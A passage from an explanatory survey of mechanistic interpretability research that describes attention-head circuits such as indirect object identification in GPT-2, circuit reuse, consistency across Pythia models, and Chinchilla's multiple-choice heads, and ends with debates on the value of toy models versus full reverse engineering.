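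The evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning at every model size. They matter for verbatim copying and probably for tasks where the answer is a label from the prompt. For tasks such as translation and antonyms, function-vector and concept heads matter more in the larger models tested. Concept heads still perform a form of induction, since they find something earlier in the text and copy it forward, but they don't use the token-matching circuit.

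## Other circuits in pretrained language models

Most tasks that a language model performs require more than an induction head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at Redwood Research, describes a much larger circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The paper studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

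The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to 1. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports only 79.7% accuracy. It presumably counts an answer as correct only if the name is the model's first choice among all tokens, and after "to" the model may rank a word such as "the" higher.

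### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked back, using a method they call path patching. It measures how much one head affects another component directly:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every head's output.
2. Do the same with a sentence that has the same structure but three unrelated names. No name repeats, so there is no right answer.
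3. Run the original sentence again, but let the chosen component receive one head's output from the second sentence. The other heads in between keep their original outputs.
4. Measure how far the logit difference between the two names falls.

The researchers first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads, which they grouped into seven classes. That is almost a fifth of the model's heads, but each matters only at particular positions in the sentence, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

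### One sentence, head by head

The table follows the example sentence from the earliest step to the output. The circuit also includes three weaker duplicate-token and induction heads.

| Class | Main heads | Active at | Attends to | Known from small models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | yes |
| Duplicate-token | 2 | second "John" | first "John" | yes |
| Induction | 2 | second "John" | "went" | yes, but with a different use |
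| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | no |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | partly |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | names | no |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | no |

The previous-token heads record at "went" that the token before it was "John". When "John" appears again, the induction heads use this record to attend to "went", as they would in a two-layer model. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Redwood's two-layer model also had heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

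In a small model, the induction heads would now make "went" more likely as the next word. In this circuit, their output instead indicates that "John" has already occurred, and where. Four later heads, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), move this information from the second "John" to the final "to", where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John".

Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads, the identity of the repeated name and its position, and found that position matters more. When they replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than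 8% of that effect.

The name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59 and copy it to the output. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names straight through each head's OV matrix. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers' queries depend on information about the sentence from several earlier heads, whereas the queries of copying heads in one-layer models depend only on the current token and its position.

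This circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, the S-inhibition heads receive the position signal through their values, and the name movers receive it through their queries. Elhage and colleagues had found mainly key composition in their two-layer model.

The negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the prediction less confident, since a confident mistake produces a high loss in training. Later researchers described such heads more generally as copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of an earlier token if the model is already predicting it strongly.

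The account leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of these together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues also did not check the weights of the induction and duplicate-token heads as thoroughly as Elhage and colleagues had in the toy models.

### Heads that take over after an ablation

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the right name to the output. They selected the eight heads with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four behaved much like ordinary name movers even before the ablation. Two attended equally to both names, one preferred the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

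The induction heads in Singh and colleagues' small models were also redundant, but several of them did the same job at the same time. In this circuit, the replacements mostly start working after the name movers are removed, so the ablation changes the mechanism it is supposed to measure. Someone who removed the name movers and checked only the output would conclude that they hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Copy suppression may also partly explain it. If a negative head lowers a name's score because earlier heads predict that name, removing those earlier heads leaves the negative head less to suppress, so some of the lost score comes back even if no other head takes over.

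### How complete the account is

Wang and colleagues require a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. A faithful circuit does the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside the circuit is replaced by an average activation. A complete circuit still behaves like the model after the same heads are removed from both. A minimal circuit has no unnecessary heads.

The averages came from the sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit depends on.

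The circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A simpler version without the negative and backup heads was more faithful by this measure, with a gap of 0.1, but it was a worse explanation because it was clearly incomplete. It failed when its name movers were removed, while the full model recovered.

The larger circuit passed the completeness test for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%.

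Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how the model could be made to fail. If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The prediction held on these new inputs, although Wang and colleagues acknowledged that people could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

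### The same heads on another task

Finding the circuit for one task is of limited use if every task has its own. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects. After a solved example, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. They used GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, because GPT-2 small did badly on the colour task.

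They first reproduced the indirect-object circuit in the larger model and found every kind of component that Wang and colleagues had described. One head, the negative name mover, behaved differently. It attended only to the repeated name and lowered that name's score, which helped the model, and it was the most important single head.

They then traced the colour task with the same method. Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) were important for both. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads find the earlier mention of the object, and mostly the same mover heads copy the answer. Between these steps, the colour task uses three "content gatherer" heads to direct the movers' attention towards certain tokens, while the indirect-object task uses three inhibition heads to direct it away from certain tokens. The only other difference between the circuits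 is the negative mover.

The percentage depends on the cutoff for counting a head as important, and Merullo and colleagues said they had no exact way to measure overlap. Still, the overlap is larger than two arbitrary circuits would share. For comparison, they found essentially no overlap between the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small and the circuit Hanna and colleagues had described for "greater-than" sentences, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

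GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three colours in the question, but only 49.6% of its answers were right. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours:

| Heads changed | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
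| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

This repair is impractical because the researchers had to know the wrong answers in advance. The gain from the negative mover is unsurprising, since that head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative. These heads work mainly by changing what the mover heads attend to, and the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average. The connection between the two types of head, found in a task with names, therefore also worked in the task with colours, where the model does not normally make good use of it.

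The label "name mover" now looks too narrow. The heads seem to copy one of several candidates from the text, and Wang and colleagues saw them copy names because the only candidates in the researchers' sentences were names.

### Circuits across model sizes and training

Pythia is a family of language models that share their design and training data, with copies saved at many points in training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters to compare circuits over 300 billion tokens of training. They studied the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, subject-verb agreement, and the choice of "he" or "she" after a name.

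Because path patching every connection at every saved step would have taken too long, Tigges and colleagues estimated each connection's importance from gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of very different sizes, either while the models were learning the indirect-object task or just before. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as the one with 160 million.

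Individual heads often changed function later in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model's performance stayed the same because other heads took its place. To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers measured how much each step depended on the expected heads. For example, if disrupting all the earlier heads' influence on the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2 points, and disrupting only the S-inhibition heads' influence lowers it by 1.4, the S-inhibition heads score 70%.

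These scores stayed fairly steady through training and were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were above 70% for the final step, which name movers and copy suppression heads carry out. The smallest model never learned the task.

Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model used no duplicate-token heads. Copy suppression heads in Pythia helped by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas those in GPT-2 small lowered the score of the right one. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

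The overall algorithm therefore carries over better than the list of heads, much as separately trained networks learned the same strategy for modular addition but used different frequencies. With a score of 50%, the known algorithm could still leave out a good deal, and the scores would not show what is missing because the researchers designed them around that algorithm. All the models were also trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues warned that the pattern might differ for harder tasks, which small models cannot do and which allow more kinds of solution.

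### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, chose such a task. They studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D. Smaller versions of the model could not do this:

| Model size | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
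|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not use it to choose the letter of the correct answer. It also failed on artificial questions that only required matching an option to a given word. An analyst who had worked only on the smaller models would not have found the circuit, but Lieberum and colleagues thought these models probably failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard.

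A study of multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla covered only the last steps, after the model has worked out which answer is correct. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. Just 45 of these components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

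Some of the heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Heads in earlier layers, called "content gatherer" heads, collect information from the text of the right answer and pass it into the queries of the correct letter heads. This resembles the end of the indirect-object circuit, where one set of heads steers the attention of another set that copies. Merullo and colleagues took the term "content gatherer" from this work. Some other heads always attend to one particular letter, whatever the answer is, and several MLPs help with only one or two letters.

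The researchers had more trouble establishing what the queries and keys represent. They found that three dimensions were enough to reproduce how the correct letter heads choose among the four labels. Four points always fit into three dimensions, so this number is less surprising than it sounds. They guessed that these dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list" and tested the guess by changing the prompts. New punctuation between the answers made little difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

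The heads thus respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the particular letters. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe how these heads work, but warned that its variable names are only roughly right. Their methods for locating components worked on a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, but their explanation of what the components compute applied much less well to other kinds of questions.

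### How often tracing succeeds

In all these studies, the researchers began with a task they expected to be tractable. With attribution graphs, the method introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, researchers can try almost any prompt. When Anthropic's researchers used these graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples, including the addition of 36 and 59, come from these successes.

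The successful graphs showed things that no toy transformer had shown. Anthropic reported features shared across several human languages and signs of simple circuits that track whether the model knows the answer to a question. It also said that the method reveals only part of what happens in the model, even on the prompts where it succeeds. The figure of a quarter depends on the researchers' own judgement of which graphs were satisfying, and it does not measure how faithful each graph is to the model.

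### Predictions for small and large models

Researchers can also compare small and large models by their behaviour instead of their circuits, using theories of what transformers can compute. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) collected seven theories that predict which tasks are easy or hard for a transformer. They tested the predictions on four-layer transformers trained on one task at a time, and on five pretrained language models that received each task in words, with three solved examples and no step-by-step reasoning.

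They counted a task as easy if at least one model scored 90% or more (after correcting for guessing) on the longest inputs. These had up to 256 items for the small models and 128 for the pretrained ones. A selection of the results shows how little the two groups agree:

| Task | Small models trained on it | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether all, or any, of the bits are 1 | easy | easy |
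| Decide whether most bits are 1 | easy | hard |
| Return the item at a given place in a list | easy | hard |
| One induction step | easy | hard |
| Two induction steps in a row | hard | hard |
| Check whether a graph contains a given connection | hard | easy |

The best predictor was C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs can be translated into transformer weights. These programs move information between positions only by counting, such as counting how many earlier tokens are brackets. C-RASP correctly predicted 16 of 19 outcomes for the small models. One of its errors was on induction, which should be hard under C-RASP because a program that only counts cannot choose where to attend based on content. Some small models that learned a single induction step on sequences of up to 32 items also succeeded on sequences of 256.

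For the pretrained models, C-RASP predicted 12 of 17 outcomes correctly. But 15 of the 17 tasks were hard, so always answering "hard" would have beaten all seven theories. On the small models, it would have been right on only 11 of 19.

Pretrained models could have induction heads and still fail at one induction step. The task used a small, fixed alphabet, so each symbol in a long sequence probably had many earlier copies, and a head that attends to all of them would get conflicting answers. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks. Altabaa and colleagues concluded that a theory of language models has to consider their data and training as well as their architecture. A small model trained on a task can show what the architecture can learn, but not how a pretrained model will do on the same task.

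### A narrow task in a large model, or a small model of the task?

This difference matters when choosing how to study a narrow task. Researchers can examine how a pretrained model handles the task, as Wang and colleagues did, or train a small model on that task alone and examine that instead. Chris Olah discussed this choice with researchers at Redwood after Shlegeris had published his counterexample about skip-trigrams, and said that he "might actually prefer" the small model.

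He reasoned that, because of superposition, a pretrained model probably has many circuits that overlap with the one under study. If researchers study only one kind of sentence, the other circuits stay inactive and the components seem simpler than they are. A network trained on a single task has no circuits for other tasks that researchers could miss, so an explanation of it is more likely to be correct.

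Olah had run into this problem himself. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by giving them only arithmetic expressions. He immediately saw patterns that began to suggest an explanation. The explanation failed when he went back to ordinary text, because the components he thought he had explained were doing other things, often as their main function. He called it a very casual investigation, much less rigorous than Redwood's work. He cared most about whether models would be safe in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation that holds only for a narrow set of inputs is little help with that.

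He also admitted that the small model he preferred avoids superposition instead of dealing with it, and that nobody knows how well its features and circuits represent those of the large one. He thought this limitation was at least easier to see.

The Redwood researcher who answered him mostly agreed. He was not sure that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small was much more interesting than a circuit from a model trained only on such sentences. He had skimmed tens of thousands of passages of web text, and the exact task seemed far from central to what the model needs to do. He still saw some use for narrow studies of real models, for instance to find out why a model behaves strangely on certain inputs, but he thought the explanation would probably have to refer to the model's behaviour on other text too.

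Later results support both worries. The explanation of Chinchilla's correct letter heads partly failed when the inputs changed. Adhikari trained tiny models on a simplified version of the indirect-object task, and two heads in a single layer were enough to solve it, without the chain of previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads found in GPT-2 small. That circuit would have been a poor guide to GPT-2 small, even though it correctly explains the tiny model.

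Merullo and colleagues' work suggests a partial remedy, studying the same heads on a second task. Doing so showed that the mover heads are more general than their name implies, which researchers could not have learned from a single narrow task or from a model trained on it.

### Wider disagreements

In late 2022, Neel Nanda argued for toy language models as a compromise. They have a few layers and are trained on ordinary text, so they must handle real language but are still small enough to examine closely. His best example was the induction head. This approach reduces the problem of narrow tasks but not that of size, since a small model may never learn a skill such as answering with the right letter.

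Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticised the field's reliance on toy problems in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). He argued that simple tasks let researchers guess the mechanism by hand, which will not work for complex ones, and that researchers should show their methods work on practical jobs such as finding and fixing faults. The work on GPT-2 is only modest evidence against this criticism. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to find a weakness, though one that was easy to guess. Merullo and colleagues used theirs to explain why a model made mistakes, but correcting those mistakes required knowing the answers.

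Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compared AI models to complex systems such as weather or the brain, whose behaviour people cannot expect to reduce to a short list of mechanisms, and recommended studying high-level representations instead of individual neurons and circuits. The partial explanation of Chinchilla's heads fits this view. The shared algorithm in the Pythia models counts somewhat against it, because a short description covered much of what models of several sizes do, at least on an easy task.

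In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads, announced that it was moving away from trying to fully reverse engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed starting from safety problems in current models, trying the simplest method that might work, and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result. Toy models can still help under this approach, but researchers have to show that they are useful on a real model. The same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had just published the weight-sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious goal of complete reverse engineering. Some researchers are still pursuing it, including Bushnaq and colleagues, who decomposed a whole four-layer language model in 2026.
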